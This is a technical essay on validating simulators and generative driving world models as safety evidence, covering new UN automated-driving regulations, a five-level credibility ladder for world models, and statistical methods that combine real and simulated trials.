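In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations agreed on two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. One, UN Regulation No. 185, comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries that never joined the older one, such as the United States and China. Those countries still have to put the regulation into their own law.

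The two texts have different legal status. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a collection of the forum's documents, records that twelve parties established the Global Technical Regulation by consensus on 24 June, with three abstentions. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of UN Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. That regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027.

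UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. The Global Technical Regulation calls for a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing, so manufacturers can't rely on simulation alone. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

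The rules also provide for confirmatory testing, in which an assessor checks the manufacturer's evidence. In a proposed explanation of this provision on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission suggests that assessors choose scenarios based on the driving system, its operating conditions and the manufacturer's safety claims. SAE International, an engineering body, proposed wording, also on GlobalAutoRegs, that would let assessors request evidence from additional scenarios. SAE describes the purpose of confirmatory testing as verifying that the manufacturer's tests were accurate, except for drives on real roads, which no one can repeat precisely.

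Under the Commission's proposal, an assessor may carry out confirmatory tests virtually, within the scope of the toolchain. Such a test can reveal that a manufacturer misreported its results or left out a difficult scenario, but it can't reveal an error in the toolchain itself. If the simulated road has too much grip, the assessor's simulated car will stop too soon, just as the manufacturer's did. Only physical data can expose that error. The late amendment applies the detailed provisions on confirmatory track tests "when confirmatory track testing is conducted or required", in the words of GlobalAutoRegs, which suggests that not every approval will include track tests.

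Authorities will also need advice on applying these provisions consistently. The forum's experts have drafted a guidance document. They expected to submit it to a committee session in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### One braking function at two levels of risk

A single simulator of a car that brakes automatically when a pedestrian steps into the road could serve two very different purposes. The uses and numbers below are invented.

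In the lower-risk use, the system assists a human driver, and the developer simulates 3,000 variations of the crossing to decide which 30 to run on a test track. In the higher-risk use, the vehicle has no driver, and the manufacturer wants to rely on simulation to show that the vehicle can stop on dark, wet roads where it has run few physical tests.

| | Choosing track tests for driver assistance | Showing that a driverless vehicle can stop |
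|---|---|---|
| Influence of the simulation | Limited: the track results decide | Strong: few other results cover these conditions |
| Consequence of an error | The developer may overlook a difficult case | The vehicle may hit someone |
| What has to match reality | Which variations are hardest | When the car sees the pedestrian, how it brakes and where it stops |
| Physical comparison | A few easy, medium and hard variations | Repeated tests across speeds, lighting, clothing and wet surfaces |
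| Who checks | Another team at the company | The approval authority, preferably with its own physical tests |

A simulator used to choose track tests could misjudge every stopping position by two metres, as long as it still identified the hardest variations. The developer should also track-test a few variations that the simulator rates as easy, to find cases where the real camera misses a pedestrian that the simulated camera detects clearly.

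The supervising driver adds only limited protection, because a car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds, which leaves little time to notice that the system has failed to brake. The risk is lower mainly because the developer will check the most important cases on the track. The United Nations rules include an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains even for systems that leave the driver responsible at all times.

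The driverless vehicle needs accurate distances. If it travels at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to detect the pedestrian and start braking, and then slows at a constant rate $a$, its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the manufacturer requires the vehicle to stop at least 0.5 metres from the pedestrian, and the simulator predicts a gap of 1.5 metres in the hardest case. The real vehicle can then travel up to 1 metre further than the simulated one and still meet the requirement.

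Now suppose track tests reveal two errors. The real car starts braking 0.1 seconds later than the simulated one, and it slows at 5.5 metres per second squared instead of 6. At 50 km/h, the delay adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance and the weaker braking adds another 1.5, so the real car would hit the pedestrian. At 20 km/h, the same two errors add only 0.8 metres in total. If the simulator also predicts a gap of 1.5 metres at that speed, the real car would still stop 0.7 metres short of the pedestrian.

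The manufacturer could therefore accept the same simulator for speeds up to 20 km/h and reject it for 50 km/h. It could also correct the simulated delay and friction, but it would then need new physical tests, because repeating the old ones would show only that the corrections fit the data used to make them.

### Where the pass mark comes from

The main objection to these procedures is that none of them sets a numerical threshold for whether a simulator is good enough. A manufacturer could write the handbook, train the staff, document every software version and still choose a tolerance loose enough for its simulator to pass, while another with a similar vehicle could choose a stricter one and fail. The European regulation leaves both the measures and the required correlation to the manufacturer's analysis. It also uses words such as "sufficiently" and "proper", which two authorities could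 easily interpret differently.

NASA's grades from 0 to 4 don't solve this problem. *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, from ESRD, a company that sells simulation software, points out that the grades are ordinal assessments of how mature a process is. They rank maturity without measuring how far apart the levels are, so a 4 isn't twice as good as a 2, and neither grade gives the likely error in metres or percentage points. Even the highest grade for validation depends on what counts as a favourable comparison.

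The UN's draft Global Technical Regulation raises a similar concern. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the draft as relying on safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics. The manufacturer has to make a convincing case that the vehicle is safe, which leaves more to the reviewer's judgement.

Defenders of this approach can reply that a universal pass mark, though easy to enforce, would often give the wrong answer, allowing some unsafe uses and ruling out some harmless ones. In the braking example, the same two errors are tolerable at 20 km/h but dangerous at 50 km/h. If the pass mark were a correlation of 0.9, for example, the imaginary World model 1 would pass despite its 30-point error on the weakest policy.

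The tolerance has to come from the decision. If $m_{\min}$ is the smallest safe gap, $\hat{m}$ is the simulated gap and $e$ is a cautious estimate of how much the simulator might overstate it, the result supports the safety claim only if

$$\hat{m} - e \geq m_{\min}$$

The same rule works for success rates. Suppose a warehouse needs a robot arm to succeed at least 90% of the time, and physical tests suggest that a world model overstates success by at most 5 percentage points. A simulated rate of 98% is high enough, because the real rate should be at least 93%. A simulated rate of 92% isn't, because the real rate could be as low as 87%. The world model is equally accurate in both cases, but only the first result supports using the arm. The difficult part is estimating the error bound $e$, which depends on how many physical trials the tester has run and how closely they resemble the new use.

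The manufacturer should also fix $m_{\min}$ and the method for estimating $e$ before it compares the simulator with reality. If it sees the errors first, it can find a reason to call them acceptable. The FDA's review of the planned evidence helps prevent this. Under the European regulation, the manufacturer defines the required correlation while analysing the toolchain, then has to show in validation that the toolchain meets it.

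This reply is convincing when the decision already involves a clear limit, such as a distance or a break-even success rate. It is less convincing for the overall safety of a driverless vehicle. The European regulation defines an unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Engineers still have to turn that comparison into many specific limits, such as a minimum distance from a pedestrian and a maximum detection delay. Competent engineers could derive different numbers, and the manufacturer, which proposes them first, wants approval.

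Explaining the tolerance at least gives the authority something specific to challenge. It can ask why half a metre is enough, or run its own track test to check that the simulator's error stays below a metre. UN experts have held a workshop on allowing virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in other vehicle regulations, with one proposal based on Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they have yet to settle the approval authority's role, among other issues.

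## Credibility requirements adapted to learned environments

The procedures for medical devices, spacecraft and vehicles assume that engineers can check a simulator's parts as well as its results, which is much harder with a world model that generates video. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Christian Oefinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich adapt these procedures into five levels that a world model should pass before anyone counts its results as safety evidence.

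In conventional testing, they argue, engineers use a trusted simulator to test an untrusted policy. Engineers built the simulator's sensor models and traffic logic and compared them with physics or recorded data, so when a simulated car crashes, they look for the fault in the policy. In a generated world, the fault could just as easily be in the world itself, so someone has to validate it before its test results can count as evidence.

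This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because NASA and the European Union demand evidence for physics-based simulators too. It also doesn't cover every simulator built from recorded data. Oefinger and colleagues exclude those that rebuild a recorded street in 3D, because the errors mainly affect appearance and testers can partly measure them against the original recording.

### The action-coverage gap

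From recordings of human drivers, a driving world model estimates

$$p(o' \mid o, a)$$

which is the probability of the next observation $o'$ after action $a$ in a situation that looks like $o$. The estimate is reliable only for combinations of situation and action that the drivers actually produced.

Suppose a model learns to simulate driving from 10,000 recorded approaches to a stopped lorry, and the driver braked in 9,998 of them. A developer then uses the model to test a faulty policy that fails to brake in 5% of approaches. In 10,000 simulated approaches, the policy fails to brake 500 times. The model generates a video of what happens next each time, although its training data contains only two such cases. Whether the policy passes depends largely on those 500 videos. Another 10,000 recorded approaches from ordinary driving would add only about two more examples of a driver not braking.

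Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. It is a case of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy collected. A worse driving policy is likely to take more actions that the data doesn't cover, so the model is least dependable for the policies that a safety test most needs to catch.

In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) show an example with Vista, an openly available driving world model. They commanded the car to steer off the road, but the car in Vista's video didn't. They added 88,000 clips from CARLA, a physics-based driving simulator, to their own model's training data, including some with random steering and speed. Human raters preferred the resulting videos for their realism and for how well they followed unusual commands. However, a developer who relies on this model's crashes is also relying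 on how CARLA simulates crashes.

Real crash footage can also fill the gap. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used 100 dashcam recordings of collisions. The researchers gave each model an image from half a second before the impact and the path the car actually took. Vista generated the collision in 9% of cases and GEM, another driving model, in 12%. A model the researchers trained on accident videos as well as ordinary driving generated it in 86%.

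In the videos without a collision, the car most often left the path the researchers had specified, for example by slowing down. In others, the second vehicle vanished. The actions came from real drivers, so unusual commands weren't the only problem. The models' training data also contained few dangerous situations that ended badly. If Vista's rate held in a policy test, a policy that would cause 100 such collisions would appear to cause about nine.

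The accident-trained model also produced more false alarms. It generated a collision in 4 of 50 safe clips (8%) from the same collection, compared with 1 of 50 (2%) for each of the other two models. The difference is only three clips, so a developer would want a larger sample before using the model to reject policies.

### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues arrange their requirements as a ladder, in which a model has to pass each level before it can reach the next.

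| Level | What passing it supports | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks plausible; no claim about policies | Scores for visual quality and consistency over time |
| L1: action-robust | The world responds to actions, and different actions lead to different results | Generated motion that varies with the commanded action |
| L2: envelope-declared | Results are valid within a declared range of conditions and run lengths | A declared range, a limit on run length, and detection and refusal of inputs outside the range |
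| L3: failure-attributable | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from the policy's | Known signs of failure outside the range, and a method for assigning the cause |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the range, good results in simulation predict good results in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

Visual quality (L0) is only an entry requirement. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers, warns that a model can score well on generated video and still drift badly once a policy acts in it.

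Refusal at L2 changes how testers should count results. Suppose a policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 rollouts, and the model refuses the other 100 because they fall outside its range. If testers drop the refusals, they will report a success rate of 100%, but the rate over all 1,000 rollouts could be anywhere from 90% to 100%. The refused cases may be the ones in which the policy behaved strangely, and testers would have to run them some other way.

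It is also hard to build a model that refuses reliably. Conformal prediction, one candidate method, uses errors on known examples to set a threshold for new ones. Its guarantee holds only if the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it can limit false alarms on familiar driving but isn't guaranteed to catch every unfamiliar case. Another method trains several models and treats disagreement between them as a warning, but if they all learned from drives that ended safely, they may all predict the same wrong outcome. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) describes one attempt to give controllable video models calibrated uncertainty, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Oefinger and colleagues say that no protocol yet exists for defining the range and reliably detecting departures from it across different kinds of robot.

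At L3, the tester must have a method for telling whether the policy or the learned environment caused a failure. If a car hits a cyclist in a generated video, the policy may have steered badly, or the cyclist may have appeared from nowhere. The method must be calibrated on real failures, such as the occasions when a safety driver had to take over. Records of these failures are scarce, and those from cars won't help much with robot arms.

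L4 is based on WorldGym, which compared robot policies' success rates in simulation with their real success rates. On the ladder, a correlation between these rates counts as safety evidence only if the world model has also passed the four lower levels.

### The test on Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on Vista and on Epona, a driving model from 2025. They used 400 short clips from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, with 50 clips for each of eight manoeuvres such as curving left, stopping and accelerating. Each model received the opening of a clip and a path to follow.

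To find out what the generated car did, the team used a program that Arai, Ishihara and colleagues (2024) developed for *ACT-Bench*, a test of how well driving models follow commands. The program watches a video, names the manoeuvre and reconstructs the car's path. It names the manoeuvre correctly in about 94% of real clips. The main error measure is the average distance between the commanded path $\tau$ and the reconstructed path $\hat{\tau}$ over $T$ points in time:

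$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \tau_t - \hat{\tau}_t \rVert$$

| Measure | Vista | Epona | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance, FVD (visual quality) | 151.3 | 159.4 | Lower |
| Content-debiased FVD (more sensitive to flaws in motion) | 51.6 | 86.1 | Lower |
| Fréchet Trajectory Distance (realism of the paths) | 2.72 | 2.59 | Lower |
| Manoeuvre matches the command | 33% | 54% | Higher |
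| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m | Lower |
| Final position within 3 m of the command | 8% | 28% | Higher |
| Longest run with average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s | Higher |

Vista has better visual scores, but Epona follows commands more accurately on every measure. A developer who chose by visual quality would pick the model that responds less accurately to a policy.

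The visual part of this reversal is less certain than the part about following commands. The two FVD scores differ by only 5%, and *Epona* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports the opposite order on nuScenes, with 82.8 for Epona and 89.4 for Vista. However, it took Vista's figure from Vista's own paper, whereas the Munich team scored both models on the same number of clips. The content-debiased score separates them more clearly. With 400 clips per model, the gap in following commands is too large for chance to explain, but the comparison wasn't fully symmetrical because Vista's videos came from the ACT-Bench release, while the team generated Epona's through its own adapter. Even if the two models were equally good visually, nobody could tell from their visual scores that one follows commands far more often.

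Both models pass L1, but this is a low bar because it only requires a match rate significantly above chance (12.5% with eight manoeuvres). The program classified Vista's car as doing something other than the commanded manoeuvre in two-thirds of clips. Both models were also poor at starting and stopping, and a driving test needs a car that stops when the policy brakes.

The run lengths in the last row allow more error than the 1.8-metre limit suggests. The team chose that limit, half the width of a US lane, to keep the car in its lane. But ADE averages the error over the whole run, including the start, when the error is small. Average error grew roughly in proportion to run length, by 1.06 metres per second for Vista and 0.53 for Epona. The error at the end of a run is then about twice the average, or 3.4 metres for both models at their limits. Some of that distance lies along the road, so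 the car may still be in its lane, but it could be almost a car's length from where it should be. At 50 km/h, a car travels only 44 metres in 3.2 seconds, the run length for Epona, the longer of the two.

The commands in this test were also ordinary manoeuvres, so the results don't measure the action-coverage gap. *Vista* (2024) doesn't measure it either, because it tests action control using actions that real drivers took and includes abnormal actions only as a demonstration in an appendix. The Munich team did not test refusal, compare the generated motion with real physical dynamics, or attempt L3 and L4.

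### Whether anyone can measure the gap

Oefinger and colleagues call a generative model's sim-to-real gap "immeasurable" because the model produces futures that no one has recorded. Yet L4 requires a measured correlation with real outcomes, and L2 calls for checks against real behaviour. Taken literally, the claim would mean that no generative model could meet either level.

The claim makes sense if it refers only to existing recordings. A recording of a driver who braked can't show what would have happened if she hadn't. But a tester can run the policy on a track with a dummy in the road and record the result. Similarly, Chen and colleagues and Yin and colleagues had physical results for the same robot-arm policies that they ran in their world models. So the gap is measurable for a particular policy under particular conditions, though measuring it may be expensive.

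Some trials will remain too dangerous to run, and no set of trials can cover everything a model might generate. Physics-based simulators have the same limits, and they also produce crashes that nobody has recorded. But with those simulators, engineers can use known physical laws to extrapolate from tested cases to untested ones. A video model gives them much less basis for extrapolating. This is a good reason to ask for more real trials of a learned environment, and L4 can't be met without them.

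### What the ladder leaves undecided

Oefinger and colleagues call their standard "prescriptive rather than empirical". They derived the levels from first principles and older simulation practice, and have not yet tested whether the levels are in the right order or are sufficient together.

The ladder's order is questionable for some uses. Several robot studies measured the kind of correlation L4 requires without giving their models a way to refuse unfamiliar inputs. Under the ladder's rules, those results can't be used as safety evidence. That is reasonable for a release decision, because without a declared range nobody knows which new policies the correlation covers. But a developer who is only choosing which of five checkpoints to try on hardware can manage without L3, since the hardware test will probably expose a wrong choice.

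L4 is too weak a standard for a release decision. It sets no minimum correlation, and a model with a perfect correlation can still make large errors, as the imaginary World model 1 does. The ladder's requirements also don't depend on how much harm a wrong answer could cause, which is central to the medical and vehicle procedures. A regulator could combine the two approaches by using the ladder to decide what kinds of evidence to request and the intended use to decide how large an error to accept.

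### Outcome levels in *Towards Safe World Models*

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, sorts evidence by how close it comes to real consequences. Model-level evidence concerns whether predictions are correct and their uncertainty is well calibrated. Planning-level evidence concerns whether those predictions lead to good choices. Behaviour-level evidence comes from actions a machine carried out, including collisions and near misses. Operational-level evidence covers continued use, including whether monitors raise the alarm in time and whether the system stays safe after updates.

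Evidence at one of these levels doesn't automatically establish another. For example, a car might finish a test without a collision because a separate safety system kept overriding a bad world model. That would be good behaviour-level evidence about the car but poor evidence about the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues therefore record separately how directly a study tested the world model. The Vista and Epona comparison tested the models directly, but its results are only model-level.

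The Wisconsin researchers went one level further by driving a van towards a pedestrian dummy in six trials and using each world model to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, braking was chosen in only 30% of decisions using Vista's videos, but in all decisions using the accident-trained model's videos. The images came from a real road, but a human controlled the van, not the models, so by this classification the result is planning-level evidence.

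The Munich team uses WorldGym as an example of the evidence required at L4, the highest level in their scheme. But Wang and colleagues place it at the planning level and mark its relevance to deployment as an open question, because it shows a correlation between rankings and doesn't measure harm from a deployed robot.

Wang and colleagues also recommend a test that could make L4 more demanding. Testers start from one situation and evaluate the same set of possible manoeuvres in the world model and in an independent reference. If $\hat{\tau}$ is the manoeuvre that the world model ranks first and $\tau^*$ is the best one according to the reference, the cost of the wrong choice is

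$$U_{\text{ref}}(\tau^*) - U_{\text{ref}}(\hat{\tau})$$

where $U_{\text{ref}}$ is a manoeuvre's value in the reference. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the reference gives braking 0.9, swerving 0.6 and driving on 0. A world model that prefers swerving loses 0.3, and one that prefers driving on loses 0.9. The testers also count how often the model calls a dangerous manoeuvre safe, separately from how often it calls a safe one dangerous, so that many harmless mistakes can't hide a few serious ones.

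The survey presents this as a recommendation that still needs validation, and it doesn't specify how large a loss is acceptable. The result also depends on the reference, which may be a controlled physical test or another simulator. Testers who use another simulator learn only whether the two agree, and Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator may share omissions with the system it is supposed to check.

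## The view that real trials stay in the estimate and simulation narrows it

The approaches described so far are all used to decide whether an environment is good enough to rely on for some purpose. SureSim, a method from Badithela and colleagues, doesn't require that decision. Testers run some trials both on the robot and in simulation, measure how far the simulation is off on average, and use that error to correct a much larger batch of simulated results. If the simulator is poor, the confidence interval stays wide, but it still contains the real success rate as often as its confidence level implies.

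The idea comes from prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for when correct answers are scarce but a computer's guesses are easy to get. Badithela and colleagues give the example of sorting galaxies by shape. People classify a small set of images by eye, a vision program classifies a much larger set, and the method uses the people's answers to correct the program's total.

### Correcting the simulated average

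In a paired trial, testers run the same policy from the same starting situation once in reality and once in simulation. Suppose they run $n$ of these. The real outcome $Y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $F_i$ is the simulated outcome. They then run $N$ further simulations from other starting situations, with outcomes $F'_j$. The estimate of the real success rate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F'_j$$

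The first term is the correction and the second is the simulated success rate. If 50 paired trials produce 35 real successes and 40 simulated ones, the correction is −10 percentage points. If 8,100 of 10,000 further simulations succeed, the estimate is 81% minus 10 points, or 71%.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if testers repeated the whole procedure many times. Let $\mu_Y$ be the true success rate in reality and $\mu_F$ the true success rate in simulation. Then

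$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mu}] = (\mu_Y-\mu_F)+\mu_F = \mu_Y$$

The simulator's success rate cancels out, however wrong it is. This is true of both physics-based simulators and world models, and the average error of an automated judge that scores the simulated runs cancels out too. The testers still have to score the real trials correctly, because nothing in the method corrects errors in those scores.

The cancellation works only if $\mu_F$ is the same in both terms. The paired trials and the further simulations must therefore be random samples from the same range of conditions, and that range must be the one where the tester wants to know the success rate. SureSim draws all $n+N$ situations first, then randomly picks $n$ of them to repeat on the robot.

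Testers can easily break this rule. Suppose a simulator is accurate on tidy tables but overstates the success rate by 20 percentage points on cluttered ones, and half the tables in service are cluttered. The right correction is −10 points. If the testers run their real trials only on tidy tables, which are quicker to reset, they will measure a correction of zero and report a success rate 10 points too high.

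### How much a simulator saves

Variance measures how widely outcomes scatter around their average. For a policy with success rate $p$, the variance of a single outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 when $p$ is 70%. Averaging $n$ trials divides the variance by $n$, so halving the variance of each trial has the same effect as doubling the number of trials.

The variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\text{Var}(Y-F)}{n}+\frac{\text{Var}(F)}{N}$$

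Real trials alone would give a variance of $\text{Var}(Y)/n$. With enough simulations the second term almost disappears, so simulation narrows the estimate if the difference $Y-F$ varies less than the real outcome $Y$. The table compares two hypothetical simulators. The policy succeeds in 80% of trials in both simulators and in 70% of real trials.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both reality and simulation | 68% | 62% |
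| Success only in reality | 2% | 8% |
| Success only in simulation | 12% | 18% |
| Failure in both | 18% | 12% |
| Variance per trial, real trials alone | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Variance per trial, after the correction | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Variance per trial, with the best weight | 0.12 | 0.19 |

For simulator A, the two outcomes differ in 14% of pairs and the average difference is −0.10, so the variance is $0.14-0.10^2=0.13$. A hundred paired trials give as precise an estimate as about 160 real trials alone. For simulator B, the outcomes differ in 26% of pairs and the variance is $0.26-0.10^2=0.25$, so the correction makes the estimate less precise than using the real trials alone. Simulator B's outcomes match the real ones in 74% of pairs, but two unrelated sets of outcomes with these success rates would match in 62%.

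The remedy is to give a weak simulator less weight. Statisticians call this the method of control variates, and Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to robots and cars. They multiply every simulated outcome by a weight $\beta$:

$$\hat{\mu}_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-\beta F_i) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F'_j$$

A weight of 1 gives the earlier estimate and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The simulated rate cancels for any weight that the testers fix in advance. With unlimited simulations, the variance per trial is

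$$\text{Var}(Y)-2\beta\,\text{Cov}(Y,F)+\beta^2\,\text{Var}(F)$$

where the covariance $\text{Cov}(Y,F)$ measures how far real and simulated outcomes rise and fall together. The expression is smallest when $\beta=\text{Cov}(Y,F)/\text{Var}(F)$, and its value there is

$$(1-\rho^2)\,\text{Var}(Y)$$

The trial-level correlation $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes across one policy's paired trials. The number of real trials needed for a given precision falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, so a correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the real trials and a correlation of 0.9 saves 81%. Simulator A, with a correlation of 0.65, saves 43%. Simulator B, with a correlation of 0.33 and a weight of 0.375, saves 11%.

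These are upper limits for large samples. With a limited number of simulations, the variance falls by only $\rho^2 N/(n+N)$, so a team that runs just one extra simulation per paired trial gets half the benefit. The team also has to estimate the correlation from its own paired trials, so it can't know beforehand how many real trials the simulator will replace. If it measures 0.6 over 20 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, which means a saving of about 5% to nearly 70%.

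### Two kinds of correlation

The coefficients above 0.9 that developers of world models report shouldn't be used in this formula because they are policy-level correlations. They compare average success rates across several policies, and can be high even when the trial-level correlation is zero.

Suppose four policies succeed 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the time, both in reality and in a simulator. Each policy's chance of success is the same from every starting position, and whether an attempt works depends on tiny slips of the fingers that no one can reproduce. The policy-level correlation is 1. But for any one policy, the result of a simulated attempt doesn't help predict the result of the matching real one, so the trial-level correlation is 0 and the simulator saves no real trials.

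Even a perfect simulator may save few real trials if chance plays a large part in the outcomes. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time from half of the starting positions and 45% from the other half, and the simulator reproduces both figures exactly. The correlation between individual real and simulated trials is still only 0.30, which saves 9% of the real trials. Averaging 20 simulated runs from each starting position removes most of the simulator's random variation and raises the saving to 27%, but no simulator can remove the random variation in the real trials.

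Supporters of measured agreement can skip real trials of a new policy by assuming that it follows the same pattern as earlier policies, but without those trials they have no results that would show when the assumption is wrong. The statistical method doesn't need this assumption, but it requires new real trials of every policy.

### SureSim on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested their method with a Franka Panda robot arm and ManiSkill3, a physics-based simulator. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to build a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the additional simulations, they took more than 2,100 digital objects from an existing collection.

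The team evaluated two policies. The first had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it with the other objects. The second was $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot policy that the team had trained further to put seven kinds of object into a box. Both could earn partial credit, such as half a point for grasping the object without completing the task. To raise the trial-level correlation, the team gave the policy the same random seed in reality and in simulation, and averaged 20 simulated runs from positions close to each real starting position.

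For the tomato policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 real objects and 700 further simulations, the average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. That saved over 25% of the hardware trials. For $\pi_0$, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%.

At a correlation of 0.72, the formula gives about 50%. SureSim achieves less than that, apparently mainly because its intervals are valid for small samples and any distribution of scores. The intervals also have to allow for corrected scores, which can lie in a much wider range than real scores.

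In another test of $\pi_0$, simulation didn't help. The team left out the hardest starting position, and the policy then averaged 0.983 in reality and 0.932 in simulation. Those averages are close, but the trial-level correlation was −0.05. The real scores hardly varied, so there was little to predict, and the simulated failures mostly added noise. The difference between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, twice that of the real scores alone.

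The first $\pi_0$ test also shows that random sampling is hard in practice. The average simulated score was 0.820 on models of the real objects but 0.772 on the additional digital objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, while the real trials averaged 0.825. If the additional objects are harder to pick up than the real ones, this drop is a bias, and further simulations would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that they had to treat their 120 objects as an approximation of the full range, because large libraries of real objects with matching digital models don't yet exist.

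### Control variates in driving and walking

The largest reductions in real testing come from driving. Luo and colleagues used a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives in 3D. They compared 138 real passages through intersections with simulations of the same passages, then added 781 more simulations. The real and simulated values for the nearest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Matching that precision with real driving alone would have required 807 passages. Unlimited simulations would have cut the variance by about 99%.

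The set-up probably explains much of this high correlation. The same policy drove in reality and in simulation, and the simulator started from a recording of the same street, so the layout and the other vehicles largely determined the distance to the nearest vehicle. A world model that has to generate the traffic itself would be unlikely to achieve as high a correlation.

In the same paper, a four-legged robot gave the opposite result. The team measured how closely the robot followed commanded velocities in 200 paired trials, and the correlation between simulated and real error was only 0.07. Training a small program to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command raised the correlation to 0.62, but it used 50 of the 200 paired trials. The variance of the final estimate fell by about 6%, a reduction that roughly 6% more real trials would have achieved without a simulator.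 The paper's own figure is 38%, which appears to leave out the trials used for training.

Badithela and colleagues also criticise the control-variate confidence intervals. The method estimates variance from the paired trials, and in a small sample that estimate can be too low. They tested the control-variate method and SureSim on artificial data with a known true average. In several settings, including those where the control-variate intervals were narrower than SureSim's, the control-variate intervals missed the true average more often than they should have. A tester with real data couldn't detect this, because the true average would be unknown.

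### Estimates without paired trials

Pairing requires testers to recreate each real situation in the simulator, which isn't always possible. They may not know exactly where a block lay on the table, or they may have simulations only of a different policy. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulated outcome $F$ with a prediction from a program trained to estimate the real result from an easily obtained description of the situation, such as a camera image. The estimate is the average prediction over many situations plus the average error (real result minus prediction) in the real trials.

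The training data can come from anywhere, including other countries, older policies and poor simulators, because the correction removes any average error. But the team must not train the program on the same real trials it uses for the correction, because the program could memorise their outcomes and its errors would then look too small. To avoid wasting trials, the team splits them into several parts and corrects each part with a program trained on the others.

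In one experiment, a robot arm stacked a red cube on a green one. The team had 5,000 simulated attempts by one policy and 100 real attempts by another. It also took 200 photographs of cube arrangements without running the robot. Cubes placed far apart are difficult for both policies, so the simulated attempts helped predict the real ones. The variance of the estimate fell in every version of the test.

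Neither driving experiment put a policy in control of a car on a real road. In the first, the team took a policy trained on recordings from the United States and estimated how far its planned position after three seconds would be from the recorded one in Germany. Adding American results and 86,848 unlabelled German scenes reduced the variance of the estimate by 15% to 20%. In the second, the team used results from five earlier versions of a policy to help evaluate the sixth, and the variance fell by 38.4%, but a closed-loop simulator stood in for the real world. That experiment supports reusing old test results, but it does not show how well they would predict accidents or near misses on real roads.

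### Simulators as advice for betting

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators in another way that also needs no paired trials. In its method, a bettor wagers against each possible success rate, starting with one unit of money per rate. The bettor places a stake before every real trial and rejects a rate once the money for that rate has grown to 20 units. The rates not rejected form a 95% confidence interval.

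Take the claim that a policy succeeds 50% of the time, when its true rate is 80%. A simulator suggests a high rate, so the bettor stakes half the money on success each time. A success multiplies the money by 1.5 and a failure by 0.5. At a true rate of 80%, it typically takes about 16 trials to reach 20 units. A cautious bettor who stakes only a tenth would need about 54. More generally, if the bettor has $M_{t-1}$ before trial $t$, the outcome is $y_t$ and the claimed rate is $\mu$, the new amount is

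$$M_t = M_{t-1}\big(1+\lambda_t(y_t-\mu)\big)$$

where the size and sign of $\lambda_t$ set the stake. If the claim is true, the average value of $y_t-\mu$ is zero, so no choice of stake makes money on average. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 5%.

Simulators only influence the size of the bets, and real outcomes determine which bets win. A bad simulator therefore leads to losing bets and a wider interval, but it can't raise the chance of rejecting the true rate above 5%. That limit covers the whole series of trials, so testers can also look at the results after each trial and stop when the interval is narrow enough. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

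Chen and Weng use a bank of simulators and gradually rely more on those that best predict the real outcomes. They tested the method on artificial data, a humanoid robot following velocity commands, a four-legged robot recovering from a push, and a mobile arm performing a version of the peg-in-hole task. Their intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 real trials or fewer.

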